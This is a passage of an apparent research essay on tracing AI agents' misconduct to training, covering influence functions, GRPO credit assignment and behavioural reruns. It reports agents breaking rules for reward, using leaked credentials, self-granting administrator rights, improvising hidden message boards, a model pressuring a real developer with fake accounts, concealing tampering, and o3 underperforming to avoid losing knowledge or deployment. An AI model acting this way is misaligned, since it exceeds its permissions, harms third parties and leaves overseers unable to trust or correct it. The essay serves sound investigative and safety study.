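where X holds the feature activations for each test prompt, Y holds the matching log-probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. To score a training example, they take one training step on it, measure how X and Y change, and calculate the resulting change in W.

This can expose side effects. One training example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups. But the readable model is rough. It correctly predicted whether a request would be refused for 64% to 70% of prompts, and on one of the three test sets, always guessing the more common answer would have done nearly as well (68.0% against 69.6%).

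Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, with and without those that seemed to have the wrong effect. Removing the flagged examples automatically raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0%. When people reviewed them first, accuracy rose to 84.0%. The larger gain is nine more correct judgments on a 200-prompt test. The researchers trained each version only once and didn't compare the results with removing the same number of examples at random. The model scored 85.0% before this fine-tuning. The method is promising for finding examples worth reviewing, but so far there is little evidence that it identifies causes.

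### Where the estimates fail

The most direct challenge to influence functions comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, who concluded that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. The mixtures destroyed the models' safety training and the harmless examples alone did not, so the harmful ones were clearly responsible as a group. The researchers then checked how often each method ranked a harmful example first. These are the results for Llama 2:

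| Share of harmful examples in training | Three influence methods | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

When 8% of the examples are harmful, a random pick is harmful 8% of the time, so the influence methods did no better than chance. Kowal and colleagues later had good results with EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test. But half of Kowal's examples were harmful, and Li's influence methods also worked at that proportion, so Kowal's results don't show that EK-FAC would work at 8%.

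Kowal and colleagues also ran a test closer to the hard case, using a public collection of conversations of which about 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest by the fast shortcut, which compares activations, kept the score at 0.8 with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. So attribution can be useful when harmful data are rare, though in this test the shortcut worked better than the influence function.

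Similarity methods find training examples that resemble the behavior, which is enough only when the cause resembles its effect. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of test problems in a model's training data and checked whether AirRep, which also relies on similarity, could find them. It found 89.8% of the copies the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it hadn't, so it was matching text regardless of whether the model had learned from it.

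Gradient methods also match on wording, especially in small models. Larger models seem to help, as in the shutdown case, and so does Concept Influence, but strange matches still occur. In a test by Dagli and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B, an open model, defiantly completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down. STRIDE traced this completion to advice for federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. The model may have learned from such text how sentences with "shut down" tend to continue, or the method may have made a mistake. Only retraining the model without that text could show which explanation is right.

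Li and colleagues also point out that the derivation assumes fine-tuning has converged, though nobody can be sure when it has. Grosse and colleagues gave the usual reply, that the formula still describes how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment. I think that is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it changes the question. A document could set a model on a certain path early in training, yet get a low score because it has no effect on the finished model. Chance also matters, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce somewhat different models, and the effect of removing one example may be smaller than that difference.

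Several stages of training complicate matters further, because pretraining text affects the final behavior only through the weights that fine-tuning started from. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extend the formula to cover this:

∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt).

Here "pt" marks quantities from pretraining and "ft" those from fine-tuning. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the pull of the pretraining example z on the pretrained weights. The pretraining Hessian then determines how far the weights move, and the fine-tuning Hessian determines how much of that movement remains after fine-tuning. The constant α represents how strongly fine-tuning keeps the weights near their starting values. In the researchers' test of tracing facts to their sources, this formula did better than the one-stage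 formula. It assumes that fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, which becomes less plausible the more post-training a developer does.

Finally, a behavior may have many small causes. In the 22-billion-weight model that Grosse and colleagues examined, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. That is a strong concentration, but 1% of 10 million passages is still 100,000. For the eight questions they plotted, no passage had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. A value of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the answer about 10% more likely.

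The influence of a group of related examples, such as all competition write-ups, can differ from the sum of their individual scores. In the model with three points, adding the estimated effects of removing each (1, 1) point gives a new weight of 2.78, but removing both and refitting gives 3.00. The error can be much larger when either of two causes is enough to produce the behavior, as in the invented case of the CTF environments and the badly built tasks. Counting either one slightly less changes nothing, so both could get scores near zero.

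*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. For a serious accusation, the scores are therefore best used to choose a few groups of data to ablate, and the main evidence should come from models retrained without that data.

### What an investigator needs, and how the choice of method matters

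Influence functions require the model's weights, because computing a gradient means running the network backward through every layer. A service that returns only text, even with probabilities, is not enough. They also require the training data in the form the model received it, and the loss the developer used. Bao and colleagues' formula for tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining text also requires the pretrained checkpoint. Bayesian influence functions and STRIDE avoid the Hessian, but they still require the weights and the data.

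Outsiders therefore can't compute these scores for the models in the 2026 incidents without the developers' help, though anyone with enough computing power can compute them for fully open models such as OLMo. An open model is an unreliable stand-in for a closed one, because the most influential passages change a lot with a model's size, and even models of the same size would have different training data.

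An influence function can mislead outsiders who have only part of the training data, because it ranks only the examples it is given. If a developer leaves out the dataset that caused a behavior, by accident or on purpose, examples from other datasets will rank highest, and the ranking will still look complete.

Whoever chooses the attribution method can influence the result. In Kowal and colleagues' comparison, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and agreement with the faster methods was generally lower. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim, even when other methods give negative results. A developer might find a method that attributes the behavior to public text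 about hacking, while an accuser might find one that attributes it to the developer's own tasks. Investigators can reduce this risk by naming their methods before they see any scores and reporting all the results.

All of these experiments used pretraining or fine-tuning, where the training text is fixed in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been through reinforcement learning, where the model generates the attempts it learns from, and Dagli and colleagues leave that case open.

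## Can a behavior be traced to particular reinforcement learning tasks?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from the text it generates while attempting tasks, and each update changes what it generates next. A developer can list every task in advance but can't tell from the list what the model will learn.

### Credit depends on the other attempts

How much an attempt changes the model also depends on the other attempts at the same task. In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts each task several times. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

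Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts a programming task four times. Three attempts are honest, and the fourth passes by copying the answer from a file it was not supposed to open. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If all the honest attempts fail, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the copying has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73. The advantage shrinks as more of the honest attempts pass:

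| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the copying |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +1.73 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.58 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 |

A forbidden workaround gains the most on tasks the agent can't solve honestly. In a group of 64 attempts, a single success would have an advantage of about 7.9. *OR Else* (2026) notes that these values depend on the size of the group and on which version of the standard deviation the developer uses. A few impossible tasks could therefore reinforce rule-breaking more than their number suggests.

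This also makes it harder to say what a single attempt contributed. In the group where every honest attempt failed, deleting the attempt that copied leaves three equal rewards. Their advantages are all zero, so the honest failures stop affecting the model too.

### From one round to a whole run

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented the first attribution method for this kind of training. They worked with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and avoided most of the difficulty by looking at one round at a time. The attempts within a round are already complete, so they form a fixed dataset. The method calculates how each record changes the weights and compares that change with the direction that would make a chosen action more likely.

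In a driving simulation, researchers examined which training records taught the model to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had scored well, regardless of traffic. Later, they were mostly records of following another car closely. The records an investigator identifies as the source of a behavior therefore depend on which training round they examine.

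Hu and colleagues also used their scores to discard records that hurt learning, which cut the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67%. This shows that the scores are informative about performance, but it is much weaker evidence that they could identify the cause of a particular act of misconduct. The researchers acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) similarly applies attribution to language models to filter out spurious reasoning that a scorer misses when it checks only the final answer.

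A score for one round can also have the wrong sign over a longer period. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, trained a model to land a simulated spacecraft and found records that looked harmful within their own round but improved the model several rounds later. Their method follows an attempt's effect through the rest of training. If Δₜ is the shift in the weights that the attempt has caused by round t, then approximately

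Δₜ₊₁ = (Uₜ + Sₜ) Δₜ.

Uₜ describes how later updates carry the shift forward, and Sₜ describes the effect of the shifted model making different attempts.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining two simulated robots without some of the data. The estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores how training unfolds. Leaving out Sₜ made almost no difference. But the check covered only two consecutive rounds, and correlations near 0.2 are too weak to support an accusation about a single attempt.

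Sₜ could matter much more for rare misconduct. Suppose a model tries a workaround in 1% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% chance of containing at least one workaround. If an early reward raises the rate to 2%, the chance is about 15%, so the next round gives the scorer nearly twice as many opportunities to reward it. Liu and colleagues leave open when this effect dominates.

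Neither method covers influence through notes that agents leave on a shared server, which occurred in OpenAI's training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12, 2026, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the shared package server asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find notes like this. The first agent had changed what later agents did without any change to the model's weights. Deleting that agent's attempt from the training data would not have removed the note from the server.

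### A planted behavior with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution can find the cause of a behavior when the researcher already knows that cause. The experiments used a set of testing tools called BehaviorTrace and an open 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

Nautiyal first trained the model to imitate ten examples in which the invented word "frobnitz" in the prompt leads to the invented word "QZXBT" in the reply, so that RL would have something to strengthen. Nautiyal then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, with four attempts in each group. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the attempts could earn an 8-point bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method should find the attempts that earned the bonus.

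Nautiyal trained three models this way, with the same settings but different random seeds, the starting points for the random choices made in training. On 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz", the finished models wrote QZXBT 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

Nautiyal had already confirmed the cause with an ablation in an earlier, very similar experiment, where the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining the models without the boosted attempts lowered the rate of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts at random had no effect. This is good causal evidence, although a fall of 15 points is only three prompts out of 20. One model still wrote QZXBT about 65% of the time without the boosted attempts, which suggests that the ten imitation examples had already taught it much of the habit.

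The attribution methods did much worse than the ablation. Nautiyal first used a single gradient for each training step and compared it with the gradient for producing QZXBT. As a control, he also ranked the steps by the size of their gradients alone, which uses no information about the behavior. The table shows what share of the top-ranked attempts were boosted ones:

| Seed | Best method that looked for QZXBT | Gradient size alone | Chance |
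|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4% | 42.2% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 42.1% | 38.5% | 8.6% |

The control, gradient size alone, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and on two of the three seeds it beat every method that looked for QZXBT. Without it, 40% would have looked like a success. Under the advantage formula, a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with boosted attempts tended to have large gradients, and the methods had found the steps where the model was learning something. Among the early steps, where all the boosted attempts were, no method did noticeably better than a random ranking, because every attempt in a step shared the same gradient.

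Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each attempt. The training logs had kept only hashes of the text, not the text itself, so this part of the study used new attempts from a saved checkpoint. Each method was scored on how often it ranked an attempt with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where guessing would score 50%. In the main test on seed 2, the standard gradient method scored 67%, and fluency, the probability the model assigned to its own text, scored 72%. By that checkpoint the models were writing QZXBT in 82% to 93% of their attempts, so an attempt without it was unusual and the model gave it a low probability.

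The results were unstable after correcting for fluency. The method based on gradient direction scored 49%, 62% and 63% on the three seeds, while the one based on gradient size scored 73%, 52% and 74%. When Nautiyal drew new attempts from the same seed-1 checkpoint, the direction score dropped from 62% to 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so an investigator who ran the test only once could have reported either result about the same model.

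One signal held on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient for the word QZXBT alone, rather than for whole attempts, with a target built from places where the model had written the word. The similarity was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. With a target that put QZXBT at the start of a reply, it was close to zero or negative. An investigator may therefore do better to score the particular command that broke into a system than the whole transcript around it, and to build the target from a real transcript. But it is not very surprising that gradients for the same word in similar contexts point the same way, and the result doesn't show that the signal can pick out the attempts that taught the behavior.

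BehaviorTrace is one small study by an independent researcher, so it can't show that attribution fails in RL generally. It covers one training algorithm, one planted word and a model far smaller than those in the 2026 incidents. Only one gradient method went through the full test on individual attempts. In some ways, though, the test was easier than a real investigation. The cause was concentrated in a few hundred steps, and a text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all of the boosted attempts, whereas a willingness to ignore restrictions has no such marker. The study's most transferable lesson is that any attribution score from a single training run is limited evidence, because it could come from gradient size, fluency or luck.

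### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a simpler approach, using AI monitors to search millions of stored rollouts, including the models' reasoning, for similar behavior.

Some of the behaviors it found had earned rewards in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, by sending it inputs and comparing outputs. The agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the library, copied the code and received a high reward. According to OpenAI's shorter account, the agent had briefly considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

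In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned a reward. These tasks fit the pattern in the GRPO example, where a workaround gains the most when honest attempts fail. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says it can't ensure that every task in such large training runs can be solved as intended.

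The monitors also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over part of one training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly flat during a run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. An outsider who saw only the overall rate would have missed the rise in serious cases.

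OpenAI believes the communication began as generalization. It trains some models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool found other ways to collaborate. This often started when an agent saved a note for its own later use or to test a system. Other agents found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began to reply. OpenAI reports that training then reinforced the behavior.

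The review therefore describes both trained and emergent behavior:

| Behavior in the July incident | Related behavior in training | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting shared infrastructure | Agents earned rewards for similar exploits | Trained, but not intended |
| Using a secret message board | Agents improvised channels, and training reinforced this | Probably emergent at first, then trained |
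| Breaking into Hugging Face's systems | Agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May | Unclear, possibly generalization |

Events in May make the July break-in harder to classify. On May 13, a training agent that needed a missing file searched for it on Hugging Face using a login credential accidentally made public. On May 26, agents used more such credentials to create a repository there and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI has found no evidence that these events were connected to the July attack, but its description doesn't give the agents' scores. If those attempts earned high rewards, training had reinforced the use of other people's credentials two months before the attack. If they earned nothing, the July behavior more likely generalized from other workarounds.

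### Examples, trends and missing comparisons

The individual examples are the strongest part of OpenAI's evidence. A stored rollout and its score can establish that the model did something and that training rewarded it. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate a finding that reflects badly on its own training. But a few examples don't establish how much the reinforced probing contributed to the July attack, and OpenAI rightly says only that it "may have contributed."

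The trends are weaker evidence. OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behavior it already knew about from the incident. This was sensible, since earlier monitoring had missed them, but it makes the review better at confirming a suspected cause than at finding an unexpected one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the trends. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of an agent's actions will flag about 5% of rollouts with 50 actions and 18% of rollouts with 200. If agents take more actions per rollout as training proceeds, the measured rate of misconduct will rise even if their conduct stays the same. A change in the mix of tasks could have a similar effect.

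Each published trend also comes from a single run, which OpenAI examined because the resulting model had misbehaved. Runs that produced better-behaved models might show the same rise. Nautiyal's three runs ended with rates of 40% to 100% under identical settings, so even a clear difference between two runs could be due to chance.

OpenAI has done a more convincing search of stored rollouts, though for a much less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI first found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It then compared RL training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures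 higher. Mentions also rose by almost the same proportion with the Nerdy setting off as with it on, so the habit had spread beyond the conditions under which training rewarded it.

Comparing attempts at the same task is important because agents mostly probe their surroundings when a task is hard. Here is an invented example:

| Tasks | Attempts with probing | Attempts without probing |
|---|---|---|
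| Easy | None | 600 of 1,000 succeed |
| Hard | 10 of 100 succeed | 18 of 900 succeed |
| All | 10% succeed | 33% succeed |

On the hard tasks, probing raises the success rate from 2% to 10%. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce probing on those tasks. Across all tasks, probing seems to make success less likely, so from the combined results alone we might conclude that training discouraged it.

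OpenAI could publish this comparison for the runs behind the Hugging Face incident without training anything new. The hard part would be identifying the behavior. A computer can search for "goblin", but deciding whether an agent was exploring its environment legitimately takes judgment. Reading the scorers' rules would not be enough to trace the behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simulation in which an unrewarded trait spread or declined under the same reward rule, depending on whether it tended to appear with good answers.

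Even the goblin investigation is not a clean ablation, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of other training data. A later decline would not show how much each change contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found many goblin mentions in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and some of those answers probably came from earlier models. So removing a reward may not stop the behavior once examples of it have entered other training data.

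### Comparing checkpoints

A developer can measure a trend more reliably by giving the same test to checkpoints from different points in training, because a change in the mix of test tasks then can't explain the result. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from one run this way and found that later versions of o3 gave more weight to their grader's preferences.

In the Hugging Face case, this could narrow down the causes considerably. If the model already attacked systems outside its task before RL began, the behavior more likely came from pretraining or imitation training. If the behavior appeared soon after OpenAI added a group of faulty tasks, those tasks would be the most likely cause. But if OpenAI added two groups of tasks at the same time, timing alone can't show which one was responsible, and the behavior might appear long after the training that made it possible.

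The developer can also estimate how much the behavior increased between two checkpoints. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* samples answers from the earlier checkpoint and divides the later checkpoint's probability of giving each answer by the earlier one's. The covariance between this ratio and a trait estimates how much the trait has increased. In the paper's main language-model experiment, a small model was rewarded only for correct arithmetic, but its prompts included hints that were sometimes wrong. The estimates closely matched the model's measured tendency to follow wrong hints. For a trait that depends only on the text, though, the covariance equals the change by definition, so the close match shows that the sampling worked but doesn't identify which tasks caused the change.

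Comparing checkpoints requires no new training, but it takes many more attempts when the behavior is rare. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 attempts at each checkpoint, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 24,000. Long agent transcripts are also expensive to analyze. METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. Shorter tests would cost less, but they might end before an agent is under enough pressure to break rules. Later checkpoints may also be better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI notes has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

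The comparison may still be possible for the internal model that OpenAI locked away, if OpenAI is willing to run a dangerous model in a properly isolated environment.

### Retraining without a family of tasks

Only an ablation, which means retraining the model without particular tasks, would directly test whether those tasks caused the behavior. OpenAI has not published one for the Hugging Face incident. Removing single attempts would be pointless if thousands of others reinforced the same behavior, so the developer would remove a whole family of environments, such as all tasks with the collaboration tool or all tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. It would replace them with harmless tasks to keep the amount of training the same, then give every version of the model the same tests.

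OpenAI's belief about the collaboration tool would be a good one to test. If models trained without the tool never start secret message boards, the belief is probably right. If they start them just as often, the habit of saving notes in shared places may be enough to produce them. Agents in the original runs could find one another's notes on a real server, so every model in the experiment would need a simulated shared server where messages can do no harm. If OpenAI instead trained the models in isolation, message boards would disappear from all of them, and the experiment would not show whether the tool mattered.

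Suppose a developer suspects four families of tasks. It could train one version on everything, four versions that each lack one family, and one that lacks all four, in case any one family is enough to produce the behavior on its own. With three seeds for each version, that makes 18 training runs. If checkpoints show that the behavior arose in the last 30% of training, the developer could start every run from a checkpoint just before then, which would reduce the total to the equivalent of 5.4 full runs but miss anything that earlier tasks contributed. For a leading developer's largest models, even one extra run is a serious expense.

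### Whether small reruns can stand in

An alternative is to repeat the experiment on a smaller model. OpenAI has put its largest planned RL run on hold while it studies model behavior in smaller-scale training. Small experiments can be informative about ordinary abilities. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen, 2026) reports a method that extrapolates from a short early part of training and keeps more than 96% of reasoning performance in tests with 13 models. But a rare exploit is much harder to predict than average reasoning performance.

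The main difficulty is that a small model may never try the behavior, which leaves RL nothing to reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this by varying how likely a model is to produce a target answer before RL begins. Suppose a large model attempts an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts and a small model once in 10 million. At those initial rates, we would expect a million rollouts to include 100 attempts from the large model and 0.1 from the small one. The small model has about a 90% chance of never trying the exploit, in which case the tasks would look harmless even if they had made the large model dangerous.

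Researchers could teach the small model the exploit first, as Nautiyal did with QZXBT, but then they would have supplied part of the behavior whose origin they want to explain. A rerun with only a few kinds of task might also fail to produce reward-seeking, if *Physics of RL* is right that varied training favors it.

A positive result from a small rerun is more useful than a negative one. If a small model starts to attack systems outside its task after training on a suspected family of tasks, but doesn't after training on repaired versions, those tasks can cause the behavior. They may not have caused it in the larger model, which also had other training. A better compromise may be to keep the original model and shorten the training, starting from a checkpoint before the behavior appeared and using only the suspected tasks or their repaired versions. This preserves the large model's existing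 abilities and inclinations, but only the developer has the checkpoint and the tasks.

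## What can be inferred from a model's behavior and stated reasoning?

Outsiders who can run a model can test it as Anthropic tested its own models, by recreating an incident and changing one feature at a time. This method, which researchers call model forensics, doesn't require the model's checkpoints or training tasks. It is good for finding what in a situation triggered a behavior, but much weaker for showing which part of training made the model respond that way.

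### Changing one thing and predicting the result

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used an AI investigator to look for the cause of a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. While explaining a script, the model said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The investigator tried various edits to the prompt and collected 30 responses to each. The most informative edit renamed the function's two inputs, which the script called "max" and "min", so those names probably caused the mistake. Anthropic's summary of the project relies only on the measured effects of such edits, because the investigator's written explanations may be partly wrong.

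Whether a model knew what it was doing is a separate question from whether its harmful behavior was trained or emergent, since training could reward either knowing or unknowing harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same project, sets out a two-step procedure and applies it to six environments in which models misbehave. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test them by changing the environment. Nobody knows the model's true motive, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

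In one case, researchers tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming mistake, and then save a small file to the project. The project already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and in its reasoning it often remarked on how much work the fixes would take.

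Two results suggest that the model was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task. When the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix, the rate at which the model took the workaround fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding effort. The model also never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that was hiding something should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but this one didn't. This evidence is weaker, because the model may have recognized a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. Even firm evidence that the model was lazy wouldn't show where the laziness came from. The model could have learned to save effort from rewards for short attempts or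 from examples written by hurried programmers.

### Outsiders rerun a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute used a similar method to investigate an incident in its own cyber tests. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. The model had described the owner as a simulated persona. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack.

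An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or making clear that the owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a second model simulating the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the first model direct questions about the owner.

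With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to.

Like Anthropic's reruns of its own Mythos 5 incident, these results are strong evidence against simple confusion. The sharp drop after an explicit ban suggests that the model was not indifferent to instructions. But the gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in circumstances where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

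Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had unusually good access for outsiders, including the full chain of thought and versions of the models without the usual blocking classifiers. But they had no detailed information about how the models were trained, so they describe their evidence about causes in training as relatively indirect.

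Anthropic does have that information. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from its reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on. This counts against the simplest version of the institute's hypothesis, in which rewards steadily strengthen the habit. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the bias. The institute could not have learned either fact by rerunning the incident.

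### How an edit can mislead

Changing one feature at a time can hide a real cause. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical problem cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate approached zero only when they removed several reasons for the warning together.

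The country seemed irrelevant at first. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made a clear difference only after the researchers had taken away most of the other reasons to warn investors:

| Other reasons for a warning | Client in Myanmar | Client in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All present | 65% | 59% |
| Most removed | 19% | 3% |

An investigator who changed only the country would have dismissed it. Reruns take much less compute than new training, so outsiders can test combinations of changes that a developer could not test through ablation.

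In a better-controlled experiment from the same study, DeepSeek R1, another open model, took a math test and found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making the questions too easy, so that nobody could properly assess R1 for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer with the same motive, while other models' rates fell by half at most. R1's concealment apparently had more to do with consistency with its earlier copy than with concern about weapons. Misunderstanding the question doesn't explain the concealment either, because R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had done it for fun.

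The same researchers got into a dispute over OpenAI's o3. In a test that another team designed, the model reads a document saying that a score above 50% in arithmetic will prevent its release and lead to the removal of its arithmetic knowledge. o3 sometimes scored badly on purpose. Aditya and Gerson knew that R1 often read this document as an instruction to do badly, so they tried to make the user's wishes clearer without forbidding low scores. In one version, they dropped a line about deployment and marked the section on consequences as meant for developers. In another, they moved the consequences into a log of past edits. o3 stopped underperforming in both, which suggests that it had been confused about what the user wanted rather than scheming to be released.

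In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, one of the researchers behind the original test objected that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehavior disappear. The researcher also shared results from 200 runs per condition, in which o3 didn't significantly underperform when a high score had an unrelated consequence, such as a spreadsheet update. But it did underperform to avoid losing its knowledge or its chance of release, even when the user's prompt never mentioned deployment. In one such condition, the accuracy gap was 10.6 percentage points.

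These results are hard to explain by confusion alone, since a model that mistakes a description of consequences for an instruction should make the same mistake about a spreadsheet. One of the post's authors agreed that the new figures met an earlier objection and called the post's sentence about o3 an oversight. The critic claimed only that some of o3's underperformance was aimed at being deployed. Neither side ruled out confusion as a partial cause or showed that o3 was scheming in any broader sense.

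The critic's comparison was more informative than clarifying the document because the two explanations predicted different results. A confused model would underperform whatever the consequence, while a model that wanted to be deployed would underperform only when deployment or its knowledge was at stake. Clarifying the document could remove the underperformance under either explanation, because the edits also made the consequences less prominent.

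### Probes for a training history

To investigate where a behavior came from, outsiders need tests on which agents with different training histories would behave differently. One option is to replace a capture-the-flag (CTF) task with ordinary office work. For example, an agent has to finish a spending report, but one file it needs is in another department's folder, and it has access to a password it has no permission to use. The obstacle and tools are the same as in a matching CTF, but there are no flags, targets or security terms.

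In a second variation, the investigator puts the missing file where the agent may read it, which makes the task solvable within the rules. Here are rough predictions for a model that has already broken out of an impossible CTF:

| Suspected origin | Office task instead of a CTF | Solvable CTF instead of an impossible one |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded practice at hacking | Far fewer intrusions | Fewer intrusions, but some remain |
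| Imitation of security text | Far fewer, unless the story resembles a known break-in | Fewer intrusions, but some remain |
| Rewarded workarounds on other tasks | Intrusions continue | Almost none |
| Pressure from an impossible task | Intrusions continue | Almost none |

These two probes could show whether the behavior came from security training or had a more general origin, but they leave each of those pairs unresolved. Comparing other models would help with the second pair. If models from many developers break in whenever a task is impossible, the pressure of the task explains much of the behavior, but if only one model does, the cause is more likely to be something about that model, probably its training.

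Limited generalization also weakens the predictions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models rewarded for cheating in training also cheated in a chess test, but that the habit carried over only to a limited extent to non-coding tasks. A model that learned workarounds from faulty programming tasks might therefore behave well on office tasks and appear to have learned the workarounds from CTFs. An investigator could learn more from a graded series of tasks than from one office task, starting with a CTF and moving to a coding task without security terms, then data analysis, and finally office work. Intrusions during the coding task would suggest that the behavior came from faulty programming tasks, while intrusions only during the CTF would suggest that it came from security training.

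Outsiders can also vary the permissions and the stakes. A model that misunderstood the limits of its task should stop when someone states them clearly, while one that has learned to treat restrictions as obstacles may look for a way around the new one. Raising the stakes, for instance by adding that the folder contains patients' records, should deter a model that weighs harm but have little effect on one that considers only its task.

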